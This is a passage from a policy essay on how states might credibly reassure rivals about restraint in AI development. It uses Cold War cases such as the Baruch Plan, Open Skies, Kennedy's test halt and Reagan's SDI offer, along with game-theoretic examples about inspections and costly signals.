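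They also suggest giving Congress more control. The defense secretary can keep details of some secret weapons programs from all but a few members and staff, and Congress could end that exception for weapons developed with AI. It could also insist on being consulted before a first strike. The wording would matter, because a 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and an attack by AI might meet neither condition.

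Rules like these create some friction, but an aggressive president with overwhelming power might ignore them. Patell and Guest therefore sketch some stronger mechanisms, which they admit the United States is very unlikely to accept today:

- It could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word.
- It could build weapons that fire only after an attack, which Patell and Guest call active shields. These would have to make up a large part of the arsenal, or the rival would worry about the rest.
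- It could install a mechanism that automatically shut down important assets, such as the power supply to military data centers, if the United States struck first.

The last two depend on sensors that neither side can fool. Someone who faked an American first strike could shut down American data centers even though the United States had attacked nobody. Storing chips abroad seems more practical, and American companies already run data centers in many countries. But the United States would want a friendly host, and China might doubt that such a host would ever destroy the chips.

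### Why uncertainty can help

Rivals probably aren't certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and abuse it. Patell and Guest think this makes reassurance much easier, because it only has to lower the risk below the point at which a rival would attack.

Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI could give anyone such an advantage, a 60 percent chance that the United States would then get it, and an 80 percent chance that it would then trample others. The combined risk is 24 percent, slightly above the 20 percent at which the rival in the earlier example would attack. Reassurance only has to lower the 80 percent to about 66 percent. If the rival were certain both that AI would give such an advantage and that the United States would get it, reassurance would have to lower the 80 percent to 20 percent. The promise of restraint may not have to last forever,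 since the rival may expect to catch up.

The argument is good, but it depends on an uncertainty that may not last. If AI keeps improving quickly, a rival may become more confident that a decisive advantage is possible, and measures that were enough one year could fall short the next. Some of the measures could themselves increase that confidence. Patell and Guest acknowledge that new rules for AI weapons could suggest that such weapons are on the way.

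### Small steps and bold ones

A government can also show restraint without waiting for a treaty. In 1961 the psychologist Charles Osgood told a disarmament group at Harvard that the two sides in the Cold War promptly copied each other's hostile moves, and he hoped they would copy friendly ones too. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he also suggested making the American early warning system work for both sides, which would show that the United States didn't intend to strike first.

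Osgood called his method graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT. A government using it publicly announces a small conciliatory step as part of a deliberate policy, invites the other side to respond in some way, and then takes the step on its own. It takes bigger risks only as the other side reciprocates, but it continues the policy for a considerable time even without an immediate response, according to the rules from Osgood's 1962 book quoted in Clinton St. Quarterly (1987). Matthew Bunn, in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), says each step should be small and reversible enough to be safe, yet large enough to convince the adversary that something has really changed. He thinks President Kennedy's 1963 halt to atmospheric nuclear tests was a successful example.

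A public announcement matters because an unexpected concession can be alarming. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2025) warns that a rival may read a poorly explained concession as weakness and exploit it. Critics at home may also accuse the sender of appeasement.

It is hard for a step to be both safe and convincing. If the sender risks little by taking it, a hostile government could take it too. In Yoder and Haynes's game, players who thought the other was 80 percent likely to be hostile needed an early round worth at least 40 percent of the main one, which is not a small step. Sarah Bidgood, a nuclear policy researcher, cites in a footnote Nicholas Wheeler's related objection that nothing in GRIT ensures that a state which behaves well on minor matters will do so when the stakes and the temptation are greater. Bidgood also notes that Osgood's later rules put much more emphasis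 on protecting the sender from betrayal, which makes the steps easier to take but presumably less convincing.

Persistence can also backfire, as it did with the government that grew more suspicious after each of eight offers. Osgood's method suits a rival who is merely unsure what to think. If the rival sees friendliness itself as a tactic, the method is suitable only if the steps soon require sacrifices too great for a hostile state to make.

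Some leaders skip the small steps. In November 1977 President Anwar Sadat of Egypt flew to Jerusalem, although Egypt was still formally at war with Israel and did not recognize it. Berenji (2020) argues in *Sadat and the Road to Jerusalem* that Sadat wanted to make Israel feel secure enough to trade land for peace. The visit was credible evidence of his intentions because he couldn't undo it. It also infuriated other Arab governments, and a leader who was only buying time would have had little reason to anger them. Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in 1979, and Israel returned the Sinai Peninsula. But the Arab League suspended Egypt, and Islamist soldiers assassinated Sadat in 1981.

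India's prime minister, Atal Behari Vajpayee, had less success when he took a bus to Lahore, Pakistan, in February 1999 to promote peace. Within a few months, India was fighting Pakistani troops who had crossed into the Kargil district of Kashmir.

Scholars usually advise against bold gestures because such gestures can look weak, embolden a rival and expose the leader to audience costs. In *Accepting Risks and Making Bold Gestures*, Berenji finds that Sadat, Vajpayee and Gorbachev made them when they faced hawkish governments, found the rivalry expensive and had reached a deadlock in negotiations. All three also tried to understand what their rivals feared. Since Berenji studied only leaders who had made bold gestures, his cases are better evidence of why leaders make them than of how often they work.

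It is hard to think of a good AI equivalent of Sadat's visit. A government could publish the weights of its most powerful model, so that no rival had to fear being without it. That would be an irreversible sacrifice, but it would also give the model to terrorists. Closing a large data center would be safer, though a rival might suspect that another was operating elsewhere.

### Inspections that reveal too much

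If governments could check whether a rival was keeping an agreement, they would have less need to guess its intentions. Limiting weapons would also save all sides money, yet governments rarely agree to do it. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, blame a trade-off between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also show inspectors how to attack the country they are inspecting.

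Suppose a country would gain 30 units by cheating undetected and lose 20 if inspectors caught it. Inspectors would have to catch at least 60 percent of cheating to deter it. The inspecting side gains 10 from the agreement, but each 10 percentage points of detection also gives it military information worth 2. At 60 percent detection, that information is worth 12, so the inspecting side would rather use it than keep the agreement. No level of inspection would satisfy both sides. If each 10 points revealed information worth only 1, the total would be 6 and they could make a deal.

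Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in some of the largest arms races of the past two centuries. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections because it couldn't otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker, while Britain resisted them because they would expose its own military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period limited large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspectors even after it had suspended its weapons programs, because Saddam Hussein believed the United States would use what they learned to locate and overthrow him. Other governments could not be sure he had disarmed, and their doubts helped lead to the 2003 invasion.

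According to the theory, an agreement would also be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspectors could learn whether a country was cheating and nothing else. The other side would know about any cheating immediately and could respond.

Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worse for weapons that are small, quick to produce or similar to civilian products. Trained AI models have all of these features, since people can copy them in minutes and use the same model for office work or cyberattacks. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) argues that general-purpose models make it cheaper to turn civilian AI to military use, which makes a state's intentions harder to read. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) adds that states want to limit a technology's military uses without giving up its civilian ones.

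Limits on the data centers that train the largest models should be easier to check. These buildings are big and need a lot of electricity, so they are hard to hide, as warships are. But an inspector who goes inside to see what the computers are doing might learn a company's training methods or how to steal its models.

The trade-off is also likely to be worse for China than for the United States. Coe and Vaynman compare a country that has a free press and civilian-run sites with one that has a state-controlled press and military-run sites. Inspectors would discover more secrets in the second country, including its economic problems and disagreements among its officials. A Chinese refusal to admit inspectors would therefore be fairly weak evidence that China was planning to cheat.

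### Would an exploiter do the same?

An offer of restraint in AI development is more convincing when it is harder to fake. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) uses "fakeability" to mean how easily someone can send a signal without doing what it is supposed to show.

Statements of concern about AI are the easiest to fake, since the speaker usually gives up nothing by making them. A statement is more convincing if it hurts the speaker, as when a president who has promised voters an AI boom warns them that the technology is dangerous.

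Published test results are somewhat stronger evidence, but an exploiter would publish the reassuring ones and keep the others secret. A developer that reports its own model's bad behavior risks embarrassment and new regulation, so such a report is better evidence of good faith. It can also frighten a rival. A report that a model is extremely good at breaking into computers may be an honest warning, but it also shows other governments that the developer has a powerful weapon. *Decoding Intentions*, a paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, adds that costly signals can bring transparency into conflict with privacy and security.

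Delaying a model's release can be good evidence of a company's intentions but poor evidence of its government's. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a product of similar ability. Delay costs money, so a company that cared only about sales would probably not have done that. But a foreign government is more worried about what the American state will do with a model than about when customers can buy it. A state that wanted to exploit its lead would be happy to keep the best models off the market and use them itself, which helps explain why withholding Mythos alarmed Chinese officials.

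CSET says that an AI company's motives may differ from those of its home country. But Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers regarded Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. If Beijing thinks that way, a company's restraint might reassure it more than it should, and it might also blame Washington for a company's recklessness.

A limit on computing power would hurt an exploiter badly, because computing power is one of the main things it needs to get ahead. It would therefore offer a limit that didn't affect it, perhaps one higher than it planned to reach or one that restricted only its rival. An offer is worth taking seriously if the limit would stop the sender from building something it otherwise would have built, such as a data center already under construction. But the rival still has to be able to check the limit, and better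 training methods could let the sender build a more powerful model with the same computing power.

Inspection is the hardest of these gestures to fake, at least if inspectors can visit undeclared sites. But even a sincere government may refuse it for the reasons Coe and Vaynman describe, so refusing is only weak evidence of bad faith, even though agreeing is strong evidence of good faith. Suppose a government is 80 percent sure that its rival is hostile, and thinks that 5 percent of hostile rivals and 30 percent of benign ones would admit inspectors. Its confidence that the rival is hostile should fall to 40 percent if the rival admits them, but rise to only 84 percent if the rival refuses.

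### Believing an offer and still rejecting it

Even a perfect signal may fail with the leader in the earlier example, who would gain 3 units from cooperating but lose 5 by dropping his encirclement narrative. Suppose he is unsure whether an offer is sincere, and he would lose 1 by cooperating if it isn't. At even odds, he expects to gain 1 from cooperating, before counting the loss of his narrative. A gesture that removed all doubt would raise this gain to 3, but he would still reject the offer because he would lose 5 by dropping the narrative.

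Even if the sender closed a data center worth billions of dollars, the leader would have nothing new to offer his own supporters. He might denounce the gesture more loudly, because a convincing one would do more damage to his story about foreign enemies.

Coe and Vaynman are less worried about domestic politics. They think hawks can block arms control mainly because inspections are too weak to rule out cheating. If so, better inspections would win over many of them. That seems right about hawks who fear being cheated, but better inspections wouldn't change the mind of a leader who benefits from that fear.

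He might lose less than 5, though, if people in his country also found the gesture convincing. In Jerusalem, Sadat spoke to the Israeli prime minister, the parliament, and the public watching on television. An American president would find it much harder to reach the Chinese public, because censors could keep his gesture out of the news or present it as a trick. Chinese leaders might then know that the offer was sincere while most of the country did not.

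## Why did Moscow reject the Baruch Plan and Open Skies?

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Nine years later it offered to let Soviet planes photograph its whole territory. Moscow refused both times and accused Washington of bad faith. Historians have since read many of the private papers, so they can ask whether Soviet leaders were mistaken, were speaking for a domestic audience, or were right.

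### An offer to give up the bomb

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, presented the American plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, 1946. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security. The authority would control the world's uranium, run the plants that made bomb material, and inspect and license all other atomic activities. Only the authority could research atomic explosives.

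Baruch also wanted swift and certain punishment for any country that broke the rules. Each of the five great powers could veto action by the Security Council under the UN Charter, but he insisted that no veto should protect a violator.

Baruch added this demand himself. He had started from a plan by a State Department committee under Dean Acheson and a group of consultants led by David Lilienthal, drafted largely by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, think the veto had almost no strategic value. If a great power started building bombs in secret, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann said much the same at the time. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto was vital, which left him little room to compromise. Moscow had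 no other protection inside the United Nations, where the other great powers could usually outvote it.

### Who would have to go first

The order of steps was a more serious problem. Baruch said that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once a system of control was working and punishments were in place. He gave no date for this, but one of the authority's earliest tasks would be to find out exactly how much uranium every country had.

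The survey would have covered the whole world, but Washington knew least about Soviet deposits. Zaidi and Dafoe call this arrangement a "hidden U.S. veto," because the United States could learn Soviet secrets in the early stages and then abandon the plan without having given up much. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, made the same complaint to President Truman that July. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium. Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to go ahead with the plan.

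Suppose that this disclosure would harm Moscow by 10 units, since it would show American bombers where to aim, and that an America without atomic bombs would be worth 30. Three more stages follow the disclosure, and the United States is 70 percent likely to complete each one. The chance that it completes all three is about 34 percent, so Moscow can expect to gain about 10, barely more than it loses. At 60 percent a stage, the expected gain falls to 6.5 and Moscow should refuse. If the United States instead gave up a third of its bombs at each stage, and each third was worth 10, Moscow could expect to gain nearly 12 even at 60 percent and should accept.

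American officials had reasons for not offering that. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, describes how the stages got into the policy. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American wartime science, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now relied on the bomb, while the Soviet Union still had huge armies. If both gave up atomic weapons at once, the Soviets would be stronger. Acheson saw the first stage as a test of good faith, and wanted the United States to keep its lead in case others failed the test. Lilienthal's consultants thought it was bad tactics to write distrust into the plan, and feared that stages would make it look American rather than international. They gave in because they expected someone else to write the section if they refused.

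Military advisers wanted even more delay. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, told Baruch that the United States should accept no limit on making bombs until inspection had been "developed, tested, and found effective." He also wanted the peace treaties with the defeated enemies ratified first, though they had nothing to do with atomic control. A paper for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, published by the U.S. Department of State, expressed doubt that any realistic inspection system was yet in sight. Together, Leahy's inspection requirement and the paper's doubt implied that the United States would keep its bombs indefinitely.

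In December 1945 American diplomats had shown the Soviets an alternative plan that also had stages, but allowed later ones to begin before earlier ones were complete. That would have made it harder for either side to stop the whole process by finding fault with the first stage.

Zaidi and Dafoe wrote their history with AI in mind, and they expect any staged agreement on a powerful technology to favor one side at some point. They also think agreement may be harder for AI in one respect. More atomic bombs add little once a country is sure it can retaliate after an attack, but better AI has no obvious point at which it stops being useful. A country that disclosed its AI secrets first might therefore keep falling behind for longer if the deal then collapsed.

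### Gromyko's reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on June 19 with a plan that reversed the steps. Countries would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish its own violators under its own laws. A committee would work out how to check compliance, and the Security Council veto would stay.

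The Soviet counterproposal to destroy existing atomic weapons was as lopsided as Baruch's plan, because only the United States had any. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, Truman refused to "throw away our gun" without being sure that others couldn't arm. American officials had also recently learned that Soviet spies had penetrated their atomic program, which made a promise without inspectors even less attractive.

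In July Gromyko said that his government could not accept the American proposals as a whole or in part. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the United States should be allowed to keep making bombs during most of the transition. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, thought the proposed authority would probably be American in practice. He had some grounds for this, since Washington and its allies dominated the United Nations.

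Soviet leaders could see at least two ways the American nuclear monopoly might last under the Baruch Plan. The United States might find fault with an early stage, stop there, and keep its bombs. Or it might complete the plan, after which an authority filled with American allies would control Soviet uranium and forbid the Soviet Union to do research that Americans had already done. If the system then broke down, American scientists would still know how to build a bomb.

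They didn't know the most incriminating fact, which was that General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project and sat on Acheson's committee, was secretly trying to buy up the world's uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that the organization set up to do this controlled 97 percent of world output. He usually predicted that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb, partly because he thought they lacked good ore, but they built one in four.

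### Two explosions at Bikini

The United States set off two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific during the talks. Truman had postponed the first test from May because it clashed with the UN discussions, according to the National Security Archive's *Operation Crossroads 70 Years Later* (2016), but it still took place on July 1, seventeen days after Baruch's speech. The second followed on July 25.

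Washington invited observers from the countries on the UN commission to support its claim that the tests were defensive. One of the two Soviet guests, Simon Alexandrov, was in charge of uranium for the Soviet bomb project. He told an American scientist that the tests were meant "to frighten the Soviets," and that the Soviets were not afraid.

He was wrong about how the tests began. The navy wanted them because air force leaders were saying atomic bombs had made warships obsolete, so it anchored a fleet of more than 90 old and captured ships around the target to see how they fared. But some influential Americans did hope the bomb would put pressure on Moscow. James Conant, the president of Harvard and a member of Acheson's committee, argued that the Russians were more likely to agree to control if the United States stayed strong and kept producing bombs. Even if Conant believed this, his approach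 gave the Soviets a reason to think the offer was a threat.

The tests also cast doubt on the American promise to stop making bombs. The plan let the United States keep making them until controls worked, and the tests were improving its knowledge of how to use them. Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, a New Zealand press report dated the day after the second test, reports Gromyko's argument that making atomic weapons was irreconcilable with using atomic energy only for peace.

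### What Stalin wanted

Soviet objections to the Baruch Plan were reasonable, but they probably didn't decide the matter. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up the program, and said Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons."

The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, in late 1946. On October 29 Molotov attacked Baruch's plan at the United Nations as a device for preserving the American atomic monopoly. Earlier that month the Soviet physicist Dmitri Skobeltsyn had warned him that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to reject verification altogether. On November 7 Molotov told Stalin that the Americans were exploiting this weakness,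 and proposed adding a call for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. Stalin agreed two days later.

The cables describe the Soviet offer mainly as a way to answer criticism, though it looks like a major concession. When the Soviets later gave details, they would accept only periodic inspections of declared sites, with no permanent inspectors, and they said almost nothing about finding secret sites. American officials dismissed the scheme as bookkeeping. Stalin might have gone further if Washington had offered to stop making bombs during the talks, but he strongly disliked having foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, and nothing in these cables suggests that he was looking for a deal.

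On December 30 the UN commission approved a report based largely on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. President Truman called the result a tribute to the plan's fairness (*Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, 1947). To Moscow, the result would have shown how the proposed authority was likely to vote. The Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further, and the talks continued until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

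### Did the Americans mean it?

Historians disagree about how sincere the Americans were, partly because the Americans' own views differed widely. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that Lilienthal's consultants believed their plan could work, but think Baruch was weakly committed at best and preferred no deal to one requiring real compromise, because he expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. The historian Shane Maddock goes further and treats the plan as obvious propaganda. Truman seems to have been interested early in 1946, but by midyear he had decided that concessions wouldn't restrain Moscow.

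Scholars also disagree about whether different leaders might have done better. Zaidi and Dafoe suspect that Franklin Roosevelt would have handled the issue differently had he lived. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko argue that Truman began his presidency more willing to cooperate with Moscow than Roosevelt had been at the end of his. Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in the fall of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy alone would have saved the Baruch Plan, because there were so many independent reasons for it to fail. They caution that much less historical work exists on the Soviet side.

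The best of the three explanations is that Soviet suspicion was correct. The Baruch Plan would have exposed Soviet secrets while leaving American bombs in place, and several of its sponsors wanted that outcome. The Soviets misjudged the motives of some people who helped write it, such as Oppenheimer, but Baruch controlled the final terms.

There is less evidence that Moscow used the American proposals for domestic purposes. A June 1946 telegram from the American ambassador in Moscow (Smith, 1946) describes Soviet coverage that reported other governments' approval of the proposals before quoting most of Gromyko's speech. This coverage was more restrained than one would expect if Moscow were presenting the proposals at home as a foreign plot. Stalin did want propaganda, but chiefly to deny Washington the political benefits abroad of its atomic monopoly. American leaders had domestic motives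 too. Some expected that merely holding talks would satisfy a public frightened of atomic war, and that they could blame Moscow if the talks failed.

Even if the Soviet suspicion was correct, it may not have been why Moscow refused, since Stalin would probably have rejected a fair plan as well. Washington could have tested this by offering one, for instance by agreeing to halt production when the uranium survey began. It never did, so the Soviets never had to reveal whether they objected to the order of the steps or to control itself.

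### Eisenhower's offer at Geneva

By 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs, and each feared a surprise attack. On July 21, at a summit in Geneva, President Eisenhower proposed to the Soviet delegation that the two countries exchange complete blueprints of their military establishments. Each would then let the other's planes photograph its territory from the air without limit. The proposal became known as Open Skies.

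Unlike Baruch's plan, Open Skies had no stages and required nobody to disarm. On paper, it treated both countries identically. Nikolai Bulganin, the Soviet premier, said that it deserved study. But as the delegates went off for refreshments, the party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told Eisenhower that he disagreed and called the proposal a transparent attempt at espionage. Eisenhower wrote in his memoirs that this was when he realized Khrushchev was really in charge in Moscow.

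Open Skies flights would have exposed far fewer American secrets than Soviet ones. Anyone could buy detailed maps of the United States, and newspapers and congressional hearings discussed its bases, budgets and new weapons. The Soviet Union closed large areas to foreigners, left some towns off its maps and falsified the positions of others. The flights would therefore have helped the United States find targets, while mostly confirming what the Soviet government already knew.

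Overflights would also have shown how weak the Soviet Union was. At an air show in Moscow that same month, the Soviets are said to have flown a few new long-range bombers past the crowd several times, and American analysts greatly overestimated the size of the Soviet bomber fleet. Khrushchev's son Sergei later recalled that his father feared the Americans might be tempted to attack sooner if they learned how vulnerable the country was.

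*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that AI agreements would plausibly face a similar difficulty in protecting sensitive information.

### What Washington expected

Open Skies came largely from experts whom Nelson Rockefeller, Eisenhower's adviser on psychological strategy, had gathered at the Quantico marine base in Virginia in June 1955. They thought the United States would gain whichever way Moscow answered. If the Soviets accepted, Americans would get intelligence and some warning of an attack, and if they refused, the world would see which side preferred secrecy. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles was wary at first of turning the summit into a publicity contest. He would soon attribute Soviet troop cuts to economic weakness.

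Eisenhower said in an interview years later that he had been sure the Soviets would refuse. He could still have meant the offer, since a person can expect a refusal and be willing to honor an acceptance. He was a former general who feared surprise attack, and he kept pursuing the idea. In May the Soviets had proposed posting inspectors at ports, railway junctions and airfields, and in October Eisenhower told Bulganin that he would accept this if Moscow accepted the flights.

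But Eisenhower was already pursuing another way to get the photographs. In November 1954, eight months before Geneva, he had approved the secret development of the U-2, a spy plane designed to fly too high for Soviet fighters to reach. It first flew within about two weeks of the summit. On July 4, 1956, a U-2 crossed Soviet territory for the first time. The Americans had hoped Soviet radar would not track it, but it did, and Moscow protested within days. The flights continued at intervals until May 1, 1960, when the Soviets shot down a U-2 and captured its pilot.

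The U-2 flights confirmed Khrushchev's suspicion that Washington badly wanted to spy on his country and would do so without permission. Eisenhower understood how provocative such flights were. He once told his advisers that little would make him ask Congress to declare war faster than Soviet planes violating American airspace.

Khrushchev may have been wrong about what the Americans would do with aerial photographs. The early U-2 flights found far fewer Soviet bombers than the US Air Force had predicted, which helped Eisenhower resist demands to build more American ones. Exposing Soviet weakness therefore somewhat slowed the arms race. But the photographs also gave American planners better targets, so a Soviet leader would have been rash to count on American restraint.

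Domestic politics explains the rejection of Open Skies even less than it explains the rejection of the Baruch Plan in 1946. A leader who denounces an offer only to impress his own public should be friendlier in private, as Chinese officials were with the American ambassador in 2010. At Geneva, however, Bulganin was polite at the conference table, and Khrushchev made his accusation in private, over drinks. The Soviet system did depend on secrecy at home as well as abroad, but that gave its leaders a real reason to fear the flights.

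Moscow's written objections were also about the terms. In September 1955 Bulganin complained to Eisenhower that Open Skies left out both countries' forces and bases abroad and wouldn't reduce anyone's weapons. The first point mattered because American bombers were stationed at bases around the edge of the Soviet Union. In November 1956, four months after the first U-2 flights over the Soviet Union, Moscow offered to consider aerial photography in Europe within 800 kilometers of the line between the two alliances. The zone would have included American bases in West Germany but excluded most of the Soviet Union. Washington found it too favorable to Moscow.

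## Which Cold War offers were eventually believed, and why?

The superpowers eventually believed some of each other's offers. A speech by President Kennedy in June 1963 led within seven weeks to a treaty limiting nuclear tests. In the late 1980s, Mikhail Gorbachev won over American officials who had distrusted the Soviet Union throughout their careers, though some took years to be persuaded. Ronald Reagan probably meant his offer to share American missile defenses, but Gorbachev never believed it.

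### Kennedy's test halt

In April 1963 Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who carried messages between the White House and the Kremlin, told Kennedy that his lukewarm replies had frustrated Khrushchev. Kennedy asked how to convince Khrushchev that he was sincere. Cousins suggested a speech calling for an end to the Cold War and wrote a draft. According to American University's *Norman Cousins JFK’s Historic Peace Speech*, Kennedy's close advisers built on the draft without input from the CIA, the State Department or the military chiefs.

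In his June 10 speech, *American University Commencement* (1963), Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries also refrained. The sacrifice was modest, because neither superpower had exploded a bomb in the atmosphere for more than five months and American underground tests would continue.

The Soviet government had some warning of Kennedy's speech because his team had consulted it informally. *Biden Must Heed JFK's Lessons on Rolling Back Nuclear Dangers* (Matthew Bunn, 2023) describes how the government stopped jamming Voice of America so that Soviet citizens could hear the speech, and how *Pravda* and *Izvestia* printed the full text. This suggests that the Soviet leader did not need his people to fear America.

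Five days after the speech, Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. On June 20 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, because messages during the Cuban crisis had sometimes taken hours to arrive. In early July Khrushchev accepted a ban that left out underground tests, an arrangement the Soviets had long opposed. Negotiators finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty on July 25. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, which each side could detect from a distance, so the dispute over inspectors no longer mattered.

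Smaller steps followed, including cuts in military budgets and in the production of bomb material. The Soviets withdrew some 20,000 troops from East Germany and the Americans 14,000 from West Germany, according to Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties?* (George Bunn, a former arms control negotiator, was Matthew's father.)

### Did the speech cause the thaw?

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni called these months "the Kennedy experiment" and thought they supported Charles Osgood's method of small, announced steps. In his account, which Clinton St. Quarterly quotes, the Soviets matched American moves and also made proposals of their own. Washington then had to respond or spoil the mood, and risked losing control of the pace. By autumn the administration thought public hopes were too high, West Germany was complaining, and an election year was approaching. Matthew Bunn objects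 in the Belfer Center article that Etzioni missed the exchanges that continued under President Johnson.

Kennedy probably didn't think of it as an experiment. Matthew Bunn says Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book, but McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, said Kennedy had no further initiatives in mind when he gave the speech. Kennedy also made the halt conditional on Soviet restraint, whereas Osgood wanted the sender to act without requiring anything in return.

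A more serious objection is that the Cuban missile crisis had already changed what both leaders wanted. Khrushchev had stopped Soviet tests in March 1958, and Eisenhower stopped American ones that November, each on condition that others did the same. These halts resembled Kennedy's and were also meant to help negotiators reach a test ban. But the negotiators couldn't agree about inspections, the two countries quarreled over Berlin, and the Soviets resumed testing in 1961. If a similar gesture failed before the crisis and worked after it, the crisis was probably a large part of the reason. The Moscow talks that produced the treaty had also been arranged before Kennedy spoke, according to the JFK Library.

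Still, the two sides had been stuck over inspections that spring too, and Khrushchev accepted the limited ban only after the speech. The near-disaster gave him a reason to want a deal, and the speech's respectful tone probably made it easier for him to compromise without seeming to yield.

Khrushchev could believe Kennedy about atmospheric tests because he didn't have to rely on Kennedy's word, but he didn't come to trust the United States about much else. At the time of the crisis, the Soviet Union had about 300 deliverable nuclear weapons to America's 5,100, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente* describes how determinedly it went on building more.

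### A moratorium that Washington dismissed

Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. On August 6, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, he stopped all Soviet nuclear tests for five months and invited the United States to do the same. President Reagan refused, saying the United States was behind in perfecting sophisticated weapons. He instead offered to let a Soviet team watch an American test in Nevada, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Reagan not ready yet* (1985).

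The Reagan administration treated the moratorium as a propaganda ploy until December, when Gorbachev wrote to Reagan and offered to let American inspectors resolve doubts about cheating if the United States joined. "Suddenly, the Administration began listening," Time reported, because the Soviets had refused for 25 years to let foreigners look around their most sensitive military sites.

But the United States kept testing. When Gorbachev extended the moratorium again in August 1986, a State Department spokesman said a halt was not in the security interests of the United States or its allies (Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1* (1986)). The administration wanted to go on testing whatever Gorbachev's motives were, so his sincerity wasn't the only problem. US government media analysts thought he was mainly playing to Reagan's critics in Western Europe and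 America (FBIS (1986)). He probably did want to put pressure on Reagan, but a sincere leader would have wanted that too.

That same month, Jack Matlock, the Soviet specialist on Reagan's staff, listed what would count as evidence. In *Note From Jack Matlock of the National Security Council Staff* (1986), he wrote that if the Soviet Union wanted peace, it would stop waging war, meaning the war in Afghanistan. If it wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons, it would start reducing them, and if it wanted to end testing, it would help improve verification.

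Gorbachev resumed nuclear testing in February 1987, after a moratorium of more than eighteen months during which the Americans kept testing. The moratorium had little direct effect, but verification improved. In 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan.

Gorbachev misread Washington too. In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the end of the century. When he got no immediate response, he concluded that the West had dismissed the plan as propaganda, and he asked visiting congressmen why they didn't "catch Gorbachev at his word." But Reagan's diaries show that he liked the idea, according to the National Security Archive, and his officials were studying whether it could work.

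### Reagan's offer to share missile defense

In 1983 Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a program to develop defenses against nuclear missiles, some of them based in space. He hoped it would make nuclear weapons useless. But a country with good enough defenses could attack first and then stop whatever missiles its victim had left, and Gorbachev feared that the Americans would gain this ability. To address this fear, Reagan promised to share the technology with the Soviet Union.

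Reagan and Gorbachev came close to a sweeping arms agreement in Reykjavik, Iceland, in October 1986. Under the final American offer, both countries would stay in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses for ten years, while continuing the research, development and testing it permitted (National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986)). They would halve their strategic weapons in the first five years and eliminate all ballistic missiles in the next five. Gorbachev also wanted deep cuts but insisted on confining work on missile defense to the laboratory. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without a deal.

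In his *Address to the Nation on the Meetings With Soviet General Secretary Gorbachev* (RRCHNM, 1986), Reagan called the American proposal the most "sweeping and generous" in arms control history. Gorbachev said only a madman would accept it (Los Angeles Times, 1986). He had told Reagan he couldn't take the promise to share SDI seriously when the United States wouldn't even share oil equipment or dairy machinery.

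This was a good reply. The United States was restricting exports of fairly ordinary technology to the Soviet Union, so a promise to hand over its most advanced military system was hard to believe. Reagan could also make the promise without giving anything up, because the system didn't exist yet. By the time it did, he would have left office, and a successor would have had to give away an enormous military advantage. Reagan repeated the promise several times, but that didn't change any of this. An American president who offered China advanced AI safety tools while blocking its purchases of chips would invite much the same reply.

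Reagan could have made the offer more believable by accepting the laboratory limit or letting Soviet scientists join the research from the start. Either would have required him to give something up while he was still president.

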